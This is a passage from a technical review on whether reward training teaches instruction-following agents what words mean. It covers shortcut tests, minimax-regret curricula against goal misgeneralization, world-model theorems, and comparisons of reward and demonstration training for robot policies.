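An agent trained on reward could learn the same shortcut. If every object had a usual place in training, the agent could earn full reward by memorising those places. In Hill and colleagues' rooms the objects had no fixed places, so memorising them would have earned much less.

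### What the tests exclude

The table assumes that the agent can carry out the movements and passes often enough to rule out luck.

| Test | A pass excludes | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out combination | memorising the whole phrase | using one word, unless a near match to each word is present |
| Paraphrase | depending on the exact wording | ignoring the instruction |
| Unseen object | recognising only the trained objects | choosing by elimination |
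| Invented word | relying on what pretraining text says about that word | copying the name, or a lucky bias when training left the meaning open |
| Instruction removed, and success collapses | ignoring the instruction | using it as a label, or confusion caused by blank text |
| New instruction, same scene | always doing the scene's usual task | going to the requested object's usual place, unless the test moves it |
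| Object moved, same instruction | repeating a fixed movement or going to a memorised place | following a familiar object while ignoring the instruction |
| Instruction crossed with a cue | following that cue | following another cue |

The tests work best in combination. An agent that handles paraphrases, changes its behavior when the request changes, finds objects in new places and resists crossed cues has passed tests that a language-blind or lookup policy would fail. Negation is another check, because an agent that only matches the instruction's words to objects will go to the object it should avoid.

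No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative to the intended concept. For any policy that passes, there is another that acts the same way in every training and test situation but differently somewhere else, just as different readings of "red ball" can lead to the same behavior throughout training. Many of these alternatives are contrived, and a network is unlikely to learn them. Others are simple rules that nobody thought to test, like the preference for objects bright in the green channel that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found by accident.

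Even in the situations the tests cover, a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. If an agent passes all 200 independent trials drawn at random from a set of rooms, its true failure rate in those rooms could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the set of rooms sampled.

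## How much variety in training rules out the wrong readings

Designers can train against some wrong readings even if they cannot test for every one. If red boxes sometimes stand next to red balls, an agent that takes "red ball" to mean anything red loses reward. Researchers accept this whether they think varied reward is enough to teach meaning or think it leaves meaning undetermined. They disagree about how much variety an agent needs and whether designers can supply it for shortcuts they have never noticed.

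### One room in fifty

Some invented numbers for the red-ball example illustrate the scale of the problem. Every room contains a red ball and one distractor. Touching the ball earns 1, touching the distractor earns 0, and either ends the episode. In a share *p* of episodes, the distractor is also red. An agent that reads only colour succeeds half the time in those episodes and always in the others, so its average return is

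(1 − p) · 1 + p · ½ = 1 − p/2

| Rooms with a red distractor (*p*) | Return of the colour-only agent | Such rooms in a million episodes | Chance of no mistakes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 200,000 | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.99 | 20,000 | 37% |
| 0.2% | 0.999 | 2,000 | 90% |
| None | 1 | 0 | 100% |

At *p* = 0.02 the mistake is easy to miss. If each point on the training curve averages 100 episodes, more than a third of the points will show a perfect score. If the agent also sometimes gets stuck behind furniture, nobody can tell from the curve which failures came from misreading the instruction. A designer who saw the curve level off at 0.99 would have little reason to keep training.

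The loss can still correct the agent, because training responds to individual episodes. Suppose a single weight θ controls the choice in rooms with a red distractor, and the agent picks the ball there with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). Its return is then J = 1 − p(1 − q), and the gradient is

dJ/dθ = p · q(1 − q)

For an agent that picks either red object equally often, this is 0.005 at *p* = 0.02. The push is weak but always points the same way, while random pushes from other episodes tend to cancel out. The correction takes about 50 times as many episodes as it would if every distractor were red, and at *p* = 0 it never happens.

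An established preference makes the correction even slower. An agent that already favours red boxes, and picks the ball only 1% of the time, loses twice as much reward as the indifferent agent, but its gradient is about 25 times weaker because it rarely picks the ball and so is rarely rewarded for it. The update rule in Brown and Young's model of maze agents contains a factor that weakens learning in the same way.

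### The shortcut as a stage of learning

A theory of how reward training proceeds gives another reason to expect late corrections. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that weighs whole policies against one another. In outline, after *n* episodes it favours the policy with the lowest value of

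nG + λ log n

Here G is the policy's regret, meaning how far its return falls short of the best possible, and λ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce it. Complexity matters most at first, and regret matters more as *n* grows. A policy that reads both "red" and "ball" overtakes the colour-only policy when

n / log n > Δλ / ΔG

where Δλ is the extra complexity and ΔG the regret saved. With *p* = 0.02, ΔG is 0.01. If Δλ were 5, the change would come after about 4,200 episodes, and with *p* = 0.002 after about 55,000.

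Real networks do not learn this way, so Elliott and colleagues checked the prediction on an agent trained by reward, without instructions, to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret fell sharply and its estimated complexity rose. For a while, the agent followed the location shortcut even though most episodes were evidence against it, and if training had stopped then, the agent would have kept the shortcut.

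Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar delay in networks trained on labels. An easy but misleading feature agreed with the correct label most of the time, while a harder feature always did. Once the easy feature's agreement passed a certain level, the time needed to learn the harder feature jumped. With unlimited data, the network still eventually learned the harder feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. It also kept the easy feature in its internal representations. If agents trained by reward do the same, an agent that has learned to read "ball" may still carry the colour rule in its weights.

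### More words, more readings

The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of features. If an object has *k* features, such as colour, shape, size and texture, an instruction could refer to any one or more of them, which gives 2ᵏ − 1 readings. That is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

If designers know what the *k* features are, they can separate the intended reading from all the others with *k* kinds of variation, one for each feature, rather than a separate kind of room for each reading. For "red ball", a distractor that differs from the target only in colour counts against every reading that leaves out colour, and one that differs only in shape counts against every reading that leaves out shape. Changing the target's size counts against every reading that requires a particular size, and the same applies to its other features.

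Vocabulary is harder because each word needs its own revealing episodes. Suppose a training world has 1,000 equally common words, each instruction tests one of them, and *p* is again 0.02. An episode that corrects a misreading of a given word would then occur once in 50,000. In ordinary language, some words are far rarer than others. Under Zipf's law, a rough rule that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a revealing episode for the thousandth word would occur only about once in 370,000. Misreading that word would reduce the agent's return by about a millionth.

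This calculation treats every word as a separate problem, which is too pessimistic if words share structure. Hill and colleagues' agent applied "not" to new words more accurately after training on 100 negated words than on 40 or 6, so practice with some words can help with others. But shared structure helps less with what is particular to a word. For example, an agent could know that "crimson" is probably a colour without knowing which one.

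### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that bears on how much variety is enough. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they show that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes must have learned how its world works. They describe the world as a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on its causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, which is much like a reward.

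A shift σ alters a variable without consulting the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The family Σ contains all such shifts and all random mixtures of them. The theorem assumes that the utility function is known, that the decision does not itself change the environment, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The agent also knows which shift has taken place. Its policy must satisfy

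E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ, for every σ in Σ

For almost all such worlds, the agent's decisions are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact when δ is 0, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof works by mixing shifts and raising one shift's share of the mixture until the agent's best decision changes. At that point two decisions are equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough of these equations determine the whole network. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

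The theorem assumes that an agent is already robust and derives what it must know, so it does not show that training in many rooms makes an agent robust. Richens and Everitt caution that a simple reward signal may not be enough, and that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine.

The bound also doesn't constrain the agent's behaviour outside the family of shifts. Suppose a designer varies the lighting, the walls and the position of the ball, but never puts a second red object in the room. An agent that follows only colour has no regret under any of these changes, but it will still go to a red box when one appears. The full theorem requires shifts in every variable, which would include the distractor's colour. For smaller families, Richens and Everitt expect the agent's decisions to reveal only part of the causal model. They also leave out changes to the utility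 function, so a new instruction counts as a shift in Σ only if the designer treats the instruction as one of the variables.

A later theorem deals with agents that pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals as logical formulas, such as "reach this state, then that one". The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to *n* steps. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

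√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method estimates probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it tries to achieve, since a competent agent will try the one it is more likely to achieve. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 with 10-step goals and 0.024 with 1,000-step goals. If the agent must achieve the goals with its first action, its choices give no information about these probabilities.

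In a test world with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. The proof covers only fully observed environments, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed ones.

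Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, as long as nothing interferes with either. A designer therefore cannot count on a long list of instructions to make up for training in rooms that never change.

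### Knowing the room and knowing the word

Neither theorem covers the meaning of words, because the utility function or the logical formula already defines success. An agent that follows instructions has to work out the goal from the words. If a function *f* maps the instruction *l* to a goal, the policy is π(*a* | *h*, *f*(*l*)), where *a* is the action and *h* is what has happened so far.

Two agents could have the same π but a different *f*. One *f* turns "find the red ball" into the goal of touching the red ball, and the other turns it into the goal of touching anything red. Both agents know how doors open and how balls roll, and they plan equally well. Given the same goal as a formula, they would make the same choices, so Richens and colleagues' method would extract the same world model from each, and that model would not show which *f* is correct.

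Measuring regret against the intended reward would expose the second agent, but only in rooms where the two readings lead to different choices. Even with the theorems, then, the result depends on which rooms training includes. Learning a good world model may still help indirectly. An agent that needs to predict how balls roll benefits from distinguishing them from boxes, which could make the word "ball" easier to learn.

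### Choosing rooms that expose the mistake

If revealing rooms are rare, the training algorithm can look for them. Let θ now stand for a particular room or level. The regret of a policy in that level is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Ordinary training reduces the average regret over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a second algorithm that keeps changing the mix to make the regret as large as possible:

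min over π of max over Λ of E[ G(π; θ) ], with θ drawn from Λ

Against the colour-only agent, the adversary would choose only rooms with red distractors. The agent's regret would rise from 0.01 to 0.5, making its mistake harder to miss.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves two theorems based on this reasoning, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the first, ordinary training stops within ε of the best average return, and a share α of the levels distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy meets the training standard and still pursues the wrong goal, though the theorem does not show that this outcome is likely. The second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mix of levels in the space, however rare the distinguishing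 levels were in training.

The experiments used three maze games, in which agents learned from reward alone, with no instructions. Each agent was tested on levels where the intended goal and the wrong one usually led to different behaviour. With ordinary random sampling, the agents needed the following shares of such levels in training to generalise correctly.

| Usual training level | Wrong goal | Share of revealing levels needed |
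|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Few keys, many chests | collect every key | about 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to help Langosco and colleagues' agents greatly, so no single threshold holds across games. Even within one game, the variety an agent needs depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn. In the main experiments, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input represented each once, random sampling was fairly robust even with very few revealing levels.

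Two methods replaced random sampling with an adversary. One stores levels with high regret and trains on them. The other also makes small edits to the stored levels, so it can produce more levels like a rare one it has found. In the corner game, both methods worked when 1% of levels were revealing. When given the exact best return for every level, the editing method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

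Longer training was only a partial substitute for the adversarial methods. In the dish game, random sampling eventually overcame the shortcut when one level in 1,000 was revealing, but it needed more than the standard 200 million steps. When revealing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match what most adversarial versions achieved in 200 million. The adversarial methods took about twice as long per run because they also had to try out levels to measure regret, but this added much less time than training for 7.5 times as many steps.

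The weak point was measuring regret, because nobody knows the best possible return outside a small maze. The algorithm has to estimate that return, for example from the agent's highest score so far on that level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom reached a high score by luck on the revealing levels, so the algorithm underestimated regret there. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random sampling.

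An adversary that looks for levels with low scores does not work either. In the corner game, such an adversary typically filled about 80% of its store with mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and the agent learned almost nothing from them. Looking for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an impossible maze is also zero.

### Varying the instruction as well

Later work extends the method to agents that receive different tasks. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) let the training algorithm choose both the task and the level. Their agents learned from reward in a grid world, but the BabyAI-style instructions were translated into formal diagrams, so the agents didn't have to learn what words mean. When they drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, and agents trained on random pairs solved almost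 nothing. Agents trained on high-regret pairs did far better.

When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues restricted tasks to objects in the room, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and random sampling worked as well as the other methods. But this restriction is a drawback for an agent that has to learn words. The fewer objects a room contains, the more the agent can infer about the instruction from the scene, and the less it loses by ignoring the text. The researchers did not test their agents for shortcuts.

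Filtering out impossible tasks can also remove useful rooms. A room with a red box and a blue ball has no correct target for "find the red ball", but it would test whether the agent settles for a partial match. If touching the wrong object earns 0, every policy has zero regret in that room, and the adversary gets no reward for choosing it. If touching the wrong object earns −1 and the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing, an agent that grabs the box has high regret, so the adversary is rewarded for including the room in training.

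Other recent methods replace regret or add a second measure to it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but has not mastered. This rule would select rooms with two red objects, where a colour-only agent succeeds half the time, but not a level that the agent always fails because it consistently pursues the wrong goal. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) combines regret with a measure of how unfamiliar a level's states and actions are. That measure would single out a red box beside a red ball only if it counted the combination as new.

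### Covering shortcuts nobody has noticed

An adversary needs only levels in which following the shortcut loses reward, not a description of the shortcut. The maze generator could produce such levels because the researchers knew about the corner and let the generator put the cheese elsewhere. When they removed all such levels from the starting mix, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese. A designer who had never thought about the corner might have written a generator that always put the cheese there.

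Independent random choices can cover many shortcuts without anyone listing them. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' grid world has six colours and four types of object. If a distractor were equally likely to be any combination except a red ball, it would be red 13% of the time and a ball 22% of the time. Both rates are well above the 2% in the red-ball illustration. Random distractors would also help against the preference for brightness in the green channel that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, because an agent looking for yellow objects by that cue would often be drawn to green ones and lose reward.

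The optimists are right that designers don't need to foresee each shortcut, but designers do need to vary whatever the shortcut depends on, and a simulator varies only what someone has programmed it to vary. If it draws the same round shadow under every ball and under nothing else, an agent can find balls by their shadows in every room the simulator generates, and an adversary restricted to those rooms can't expose the mistake.

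The reward must also be right in the unusual rooms. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that it is, but acknowledges that real reward functions may fail in rare cases. For "red ball", this means deciding whether a ball with red and white stripes counts. An adversary searching for high regret may select such cases, since a wrongly programmed reward can produce high regret just as a misbehaving agent can. Somebody who knows what the words mean then has to judge these cases, and for a large vocabulary that could take more work than generating the rooms.

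## Whether reward teaches meaning better than demonstration

A person who knows what an instruction means can judge whether an agent fetched the right ball, but can also show the agent how to do it. Most robot policies are trained to copy such demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued influentially in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that copying is the worse way to learn. RL is reinforcement learning, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which here means cloning. If they are right, an agent that learns by trial and error should follow instructions correctly in more situations than one that copies. Training on reward often does make behaviour more robust, but it is less clear that the improvement has much to do with learning what instructions mean.

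### How the two signals change a policy

Cloning and policy gradient update a network in similar ways:

cloning: E[ ∇ log π(a\* | o, l) ], over demonstrated actions a\*

reward: E[ ∇ log π(a | o, l) · A ], over the agent's own actions a

In cloning, the agent learns from situations the demonstrator reached, whereas in reward training it learns from situations it reaches itself. Reward training can also make an action less probable if its advantage A, the return minus the return the agent expected, is negative. Cloning makes every recorded action more probable, however it turned out.

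Learning from its own attempts mainly helps an agent move well. A robot trained to imitate demonstrations makes further mistakes once it drifts off the demonstrated path, because no demonstration covers the positions it enters. In the worst case, the lost reward grows with the square of the episode's length. A robot that learns from its own attempts practices recovering from these mistakes.

Reward's ability to discourage actions has more to do with meaning. In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) argue that demonstrations show a policy what the expert did but not which other behaviours would have been wrong. An agent trained on reward loses reward if it goes to the red box when told to find the red ball. However, cloning also carries some of this information, because raising the probability of a turn towards the ball lowers the probability of a turn towards the box.

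Policies that act alike in every training room earn the same return and fit the demonstrations equally well, so neither reward nor demonstration can distinguish between them. Any advantage of reward over demonstration must therefore come from how training proceeds or from which situations it covers.

### Cards and street corners

Chu and colleagues compared reward with demonstration on tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gave these values each time. In a navigation task set in real cities, the model followed written directions past landmarks. It chose compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Other tests kept the rules and changed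 the images, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, on demonstrations. They then trained one copy on more demonstrations and another with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates, except in the two rows with new directions, which show the share of correct steps.

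| Test | Starting point | More demonstrations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

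The experiment is better evidence that training on demonstrations can destroy an ability than that reward can create one. Reward helped and further demonstrations hurt in every row, but in the text version of the navigation task, the model already took 80.8% of steps correctly before the comparison began. Reward raised that figure by 11 points, while further demonstrations lowered it by almost 80.

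The card rule was also redundant in training because the prompt stated the same values every time. A model could ignore the rule without doing worse under either training signal. The reward-trained model's success with the new values shows that it still used the rule at least to some extent.

Training on reward does not always preserve such abilities. Carta and colleagues' reward-trained Flan-T5 did somewhat better than copies trained on demonstrations, but it failed when its commands were replaced with synonyms. Chu and colleagues' model was larger and generated free text, which may explain the difference.

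The advantage of reward in the card game also depended on retries. After each wrong answer, a checking program identified the error and the model could try again. When the cards were given as text, training with up to ten checks improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points, but training with a single check improved it by only 0.48. Without any initial fine-tuning on demonstrations, every reward run failed because the model rambled and its answers could not be scored. Reward also could not restore performance under the new rule when training started from a model that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations for too long.

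Later work has questioned the explanation for reward's better generalisation more than the result itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the result and tries to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations. It also notes that fine-tuning relatively small models on a stronger model's answers can match or beat training on reward in some settings. If better examples can close the gap, demonstration's weakness is partly due to the examples used rather than to copying itself.

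### One object on the table

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared reward with demonstration on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that contains a 7-billion-parameter language model and had already been trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

The reward-trained policy therefore had plenty of training besides reward. The researchers also trained OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations of the task as a warm-up before using PPO, which gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The warm-up roughly halved the practice the policy needed but made little difference to its final reward.

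A motion-planning program supplied 16,000 demonstrations for the demonstration-trained policy. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000 but chose 16,000 because performance levelled off there. Both the reward and demonstration training varied the table's appearance, the object and its position. The table below gives the main results, with demonstration first in each pair.

| Test | Success | Grasp accuracy |
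|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 0.781 / 0.938 | 0.922 / 0.974 |
| New phrasings | 0.672 / 0.891 | 0.885 / 0.969 |
| Unseen object | 0.453 / 0.714 | 0.818 / 0.875 |
| Unseen receptacle | 0.615 / 0.750 | 0.844 / 0.911 |
| Two seen objects | 0.615 / 0.750 | 0.797 / 0.823 |
| Two unseen objects | 0.297 / 0.578 | 0.656 / 0.750 |
| Two unseen receptacles | 0.458 / 0.599 | 0.865 / 0.885 |
| New starting pose for the robot | 0.339 / 0.797 | 0.646 / 0.917 |
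| Object moved mid-episode | 0.286 / 0.745 | 0.573 / 0.891 |

The reward-trained policy succeeded more often on every test. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward substantially improves "semantic understanding" as well as movement.

The training scenes give a reason for doubt. Each contained one object and one receptacle, always the same yellow plate, and the instruction was to put the object on the plate, so the camera image alone was enough to identify the task. A policy that ignored the instruction could have earned full reward, and the bound in *APT* implies that the instruction could not have reduced the loss from copying demonstrations either.

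The phrasing test used the same kind of scene. It reworded instructions, for example changing "put the carrot on the plate" to "the carrot should be placed on the plate", but the carrot was still the only thing to pick up, so a policy that ignored the text would have passed. The reward-trained policy kept 95% of its usual success rate and the demonstration-trained one kept 86%, but the reward-trained policy could also have dropped less because it relied less on the instruction. The test with one unseen object has the same flaw, since the robot could succeed by grasping whatever was there.

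### Choosing the object or carrying it

The two-object tests are more informative because only the instruction identifies the target. A robot that chose at random would pick the right object half the time, so adding a second object would roughly halve its success rate. The table shows how much of its success rate each policy kept with a second object or receptacle.

| Added to the scene | Demonstration | Reward |
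|---|---|---|
| A second seen object | 79% | 80% |
| A second unseen object | 66% | 81% |
| A second unseen receptacle | 74% | 80% |

With familiar objects, the two policies lost almost the same share of their success, so there is no sign that reward improved the choice of object. With unfamiliar objects, the reward-trained policy kept a larger share of its success. This calculation is rough because a second object can also lower success by getting in the gripper's way.

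With two seen objects, reward raised grasp accuracy by only 0.026 but raised success by 0.135. These results could help show whether the remaining advantage comes from choosing the right object or from moving, but the interpretation depends on whether grasp accuracy counts only grasps of the requested object. Liu and colleagues do not define the measure.

Grasp accuracy probably counted only grasps of the correct object. The reward was for grasping the "correct object", and accuracy fell when the researchers added a second object. If any grasp had counted, a second object would have offered another chance to score. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) counted grasps of any object, using a different robot policy that learned from 10,000 demonstrations, and the rate fell when the researchers cut the number of objects from five to two. They suggest that an arm that ignores the instruction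 is less likely to grasp something by accident when there are fewer objects.

On that reading, most of the reward-trained policy's advantage arises after the grasp. With two seen objects, the demonstration-trained policy finished 77% of the episodes in which it grasped the target, and the reward-trained policy finished 91%. If the demonstration-trained policy had matched that rate, the gap in success would have shrunk by about four fifths. With two unseen objects, matching the reward-trained policy's rate would have shrunk the gap by about three quarters.

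Liu and colleagues' recordings fit this explanation. In one episode with an unseen object, the demonstration-trained robot kept trying to grasp the object it was already holding, while the reward-trained robot lifted it and completed the task. The biggest gains in success came when the robot started in a new pose or the object moved mid-episode, and neither change affected what the instruction required. If grasp accuracy counted grasps of any object, though, some of the failures after the grasp would come from choosing the wrong object, and movement would explain less of the gap.

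A better measure would directly separate understanding an instruction from completing the task. *APT* reports how often a policy goes for the requested object, whether or not it completes the task. On one set of tests, its own policy did so 82% of the time and π0.5 did so 62% of the time, though both learned by imitation.

Still, both of Liu and colleagues' policies must have made some use of the instruction. With two seen objects, a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed at most half the time, but these policies scored 0.615 and 0.750. Reward cannot have taught them this, because it never depended on the instruction during training. The ability must have come largely from OpenVLA's earlier training on text, images and robot demonstrations, and fine-tuning preserved some of it. As in the navigation task, training on reward may have damaged the ability less than copying demonstrations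 did.

### Repeating the comparison with a better baseline

A comparison between reward and demonstration also depends on how well each method was used. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, July 2026) repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment. Its demonstration policy, trained on 2,000 demonstrations for 7,500 steps, outperformed the published policy, which was trained on 16,000 demonstrations for 60,000 steps. Copying demonstrations for too long had apparently made the published policy worse.

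Poyarkov and colleagues also tried combining the signals. One method added a penalty for departing from the demonstration-trained policy:

L = L_reward + β · KL( π_demo ‖ π )

KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the demonstration-trained one. The weight β was 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps of practice and fell to zero by step 300,000, after which only reward shaped the policy. Another method mixed ordinary cloning into the reward training on the same schedule. The table groups the tests by what changed.

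| Training | Steps of practice | Training setting | Language | Movement | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Reward | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Reward | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Reward, starting from the demonstration policy | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Reward plus the penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
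| Reward plus cloning | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With the better baseline, reward's advantage in vision almost vanished. In the language tests, the advantage was 0.15 after two million steps, compared with an average of about 0.19 from Liu and colleagues' results. In the movement tests, it was still 0.36. After one million steps, the reward-trained policy was barely ahead on language, at 0.62 against 0.60, although it was also not yet good at the training task.

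The language score combines new phrasings, unseen objects and scenes with two objects, so it can't show whether the robot became better at choosing between objects. Each training scene still contained only one object. The differences between the combined methods are also uncertain, because Poyarkov and colleagues trained only one or two copies of each.

The penalty nonetheless helped. A policy kept close to the demonstrations early in training did as well after one million steps as plain reward did after two. Starting from the demonstration policy instead worked less well, especially for movement, perhaps because a network that already fits the demonstrations closely is harder to change with reward. Designers can therefore use both demonstrations and reward.

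### When the reward depends on the instruction

To test whether reward teaches meaning, researchers need training scenes in which different instructions call for different actions. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one such task, in which a robot faces three cubes of different colours and the instruction names the one to push.

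The researchers first trained policies on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. They then trained them further with reward in simulation, while continuing to train them to imitate real demonstrations so that they would still work on the physical robot. In simulation, the reward rose as the gripper approached the named cube and as that cube moved towards its goal, so a policy that pushed cubes at random would have missed most of the reward.

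On the real robot, reward training raised OpenVLA's success at pushing the named cube from 51.7% to 68.3%, and π0.5's from 10.0% to 18.3%. Choosing a cube at random could give at most 33.3%, so OpenVLA was clearly using the instruction both before and after reward training. π0.5 scored below what guessing could achieve, so it often failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong cube. Pushing the wrong cube and failing to make proper contact both counted as failures, so these figures don't show which of them reward training reduced. With 60 trials per policy, gains of this size could also be partly luck.

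The same training helped much more with opening a drawer, where there was no choice of object. OpenVLA went from 0% to 35% and π0.5 from 10% to 65%. For π0.5, reward changed only the part of the network that produces actions, so it could have changed how the policy used the name of a cube, but not how the frozen vision-language part represented that name.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether reward helps only because it produces better examples. They had a reward-trained policy open the drawer in simulation, then trained π0.5 to copy its recorded attempts alongside the same 20 real demonstrations. The copying policy succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary simulated demonstrations and 65% for direct practice. On the task of putting an object in a bowl, copying such recordings succeeded 75.0% of the time and direct practice 81.3%. Better examples can close much of the gap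 on some tasks, but practice still adds something on others.

Reward can also fail to correct a robot that consistently chooses the wrong object. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same instruction. The advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a robot goes for the wrong object in all eight attempts, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. A demonstration of the right movement would help at once.

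In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy that uses the failed attempts. In their example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts some tape there instead. A vision-language model processes the recording and generates an instruction that fits what the robot did, "put the tape in the bowl". It then scores all the attempts in the group under that instruction, and the policy trains on both these scores and the original ones.

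In simulation, the method needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the same success rate on familiar scenes with changed instructions. On a real robot that began with no successes, it reached 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. But the researchers tested the policies on the same tasks they had practised, so the results show how quickly reward can teach a new instruction, not how far the policy generalises. The new instructions also came from a pretrained model that had already learned what "tape" and "container" meant.

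### Reward-trained policies under changed instructions

Kondoh and colleagues came closer to a counterfactual test of whether a reward-trained policy follows an instruction it has not practised. They trained π0.5 on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, where some tests reword the original instruction and others move the objects or ask for a different task.

Their method trains a reward from demonstrations alone. It takes an expert's movement, pairs it with an instruction for another task and teaches a classifier, D_match, that the two do not belong together. A second classifier, D_expert, learns to tell the expert's movements from the policy's. The reward is a weighted sum:

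r = (1 − w) log D_expert + w log D_match

Xu and colleagues pair a failed attempt with a new instruction that it fulfills, so it counts as a success. Kondoh and colleagues do the reverse, pairing a successful movement with an instruction it doesn't fulfill. The table shows their results averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Training | Reworded instruction | Objects moved | Different task |
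|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Reward without mismatched instructions | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The policies perform almost equally well on reworded instructions, because the movement they already learned still works. Training without mismatched instructions produced most of the gain when the objects were moved, but most of the gain when the task changed came from adding those instructions. A reward that depends on whether the movement fits the instruction therefore seems to help with instructions in particular.

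However, the agent never acted during this training. It copied expert movements and gave more weight to those with a high estimated advantage, so the method is closer to selective imitation than to trial and error. The classifier also learned from the demonstrations which words go with which movements. Even with the full method, the policy failed at more than half of the changed tasks, and the success rates do not show how often it went back to the original object.

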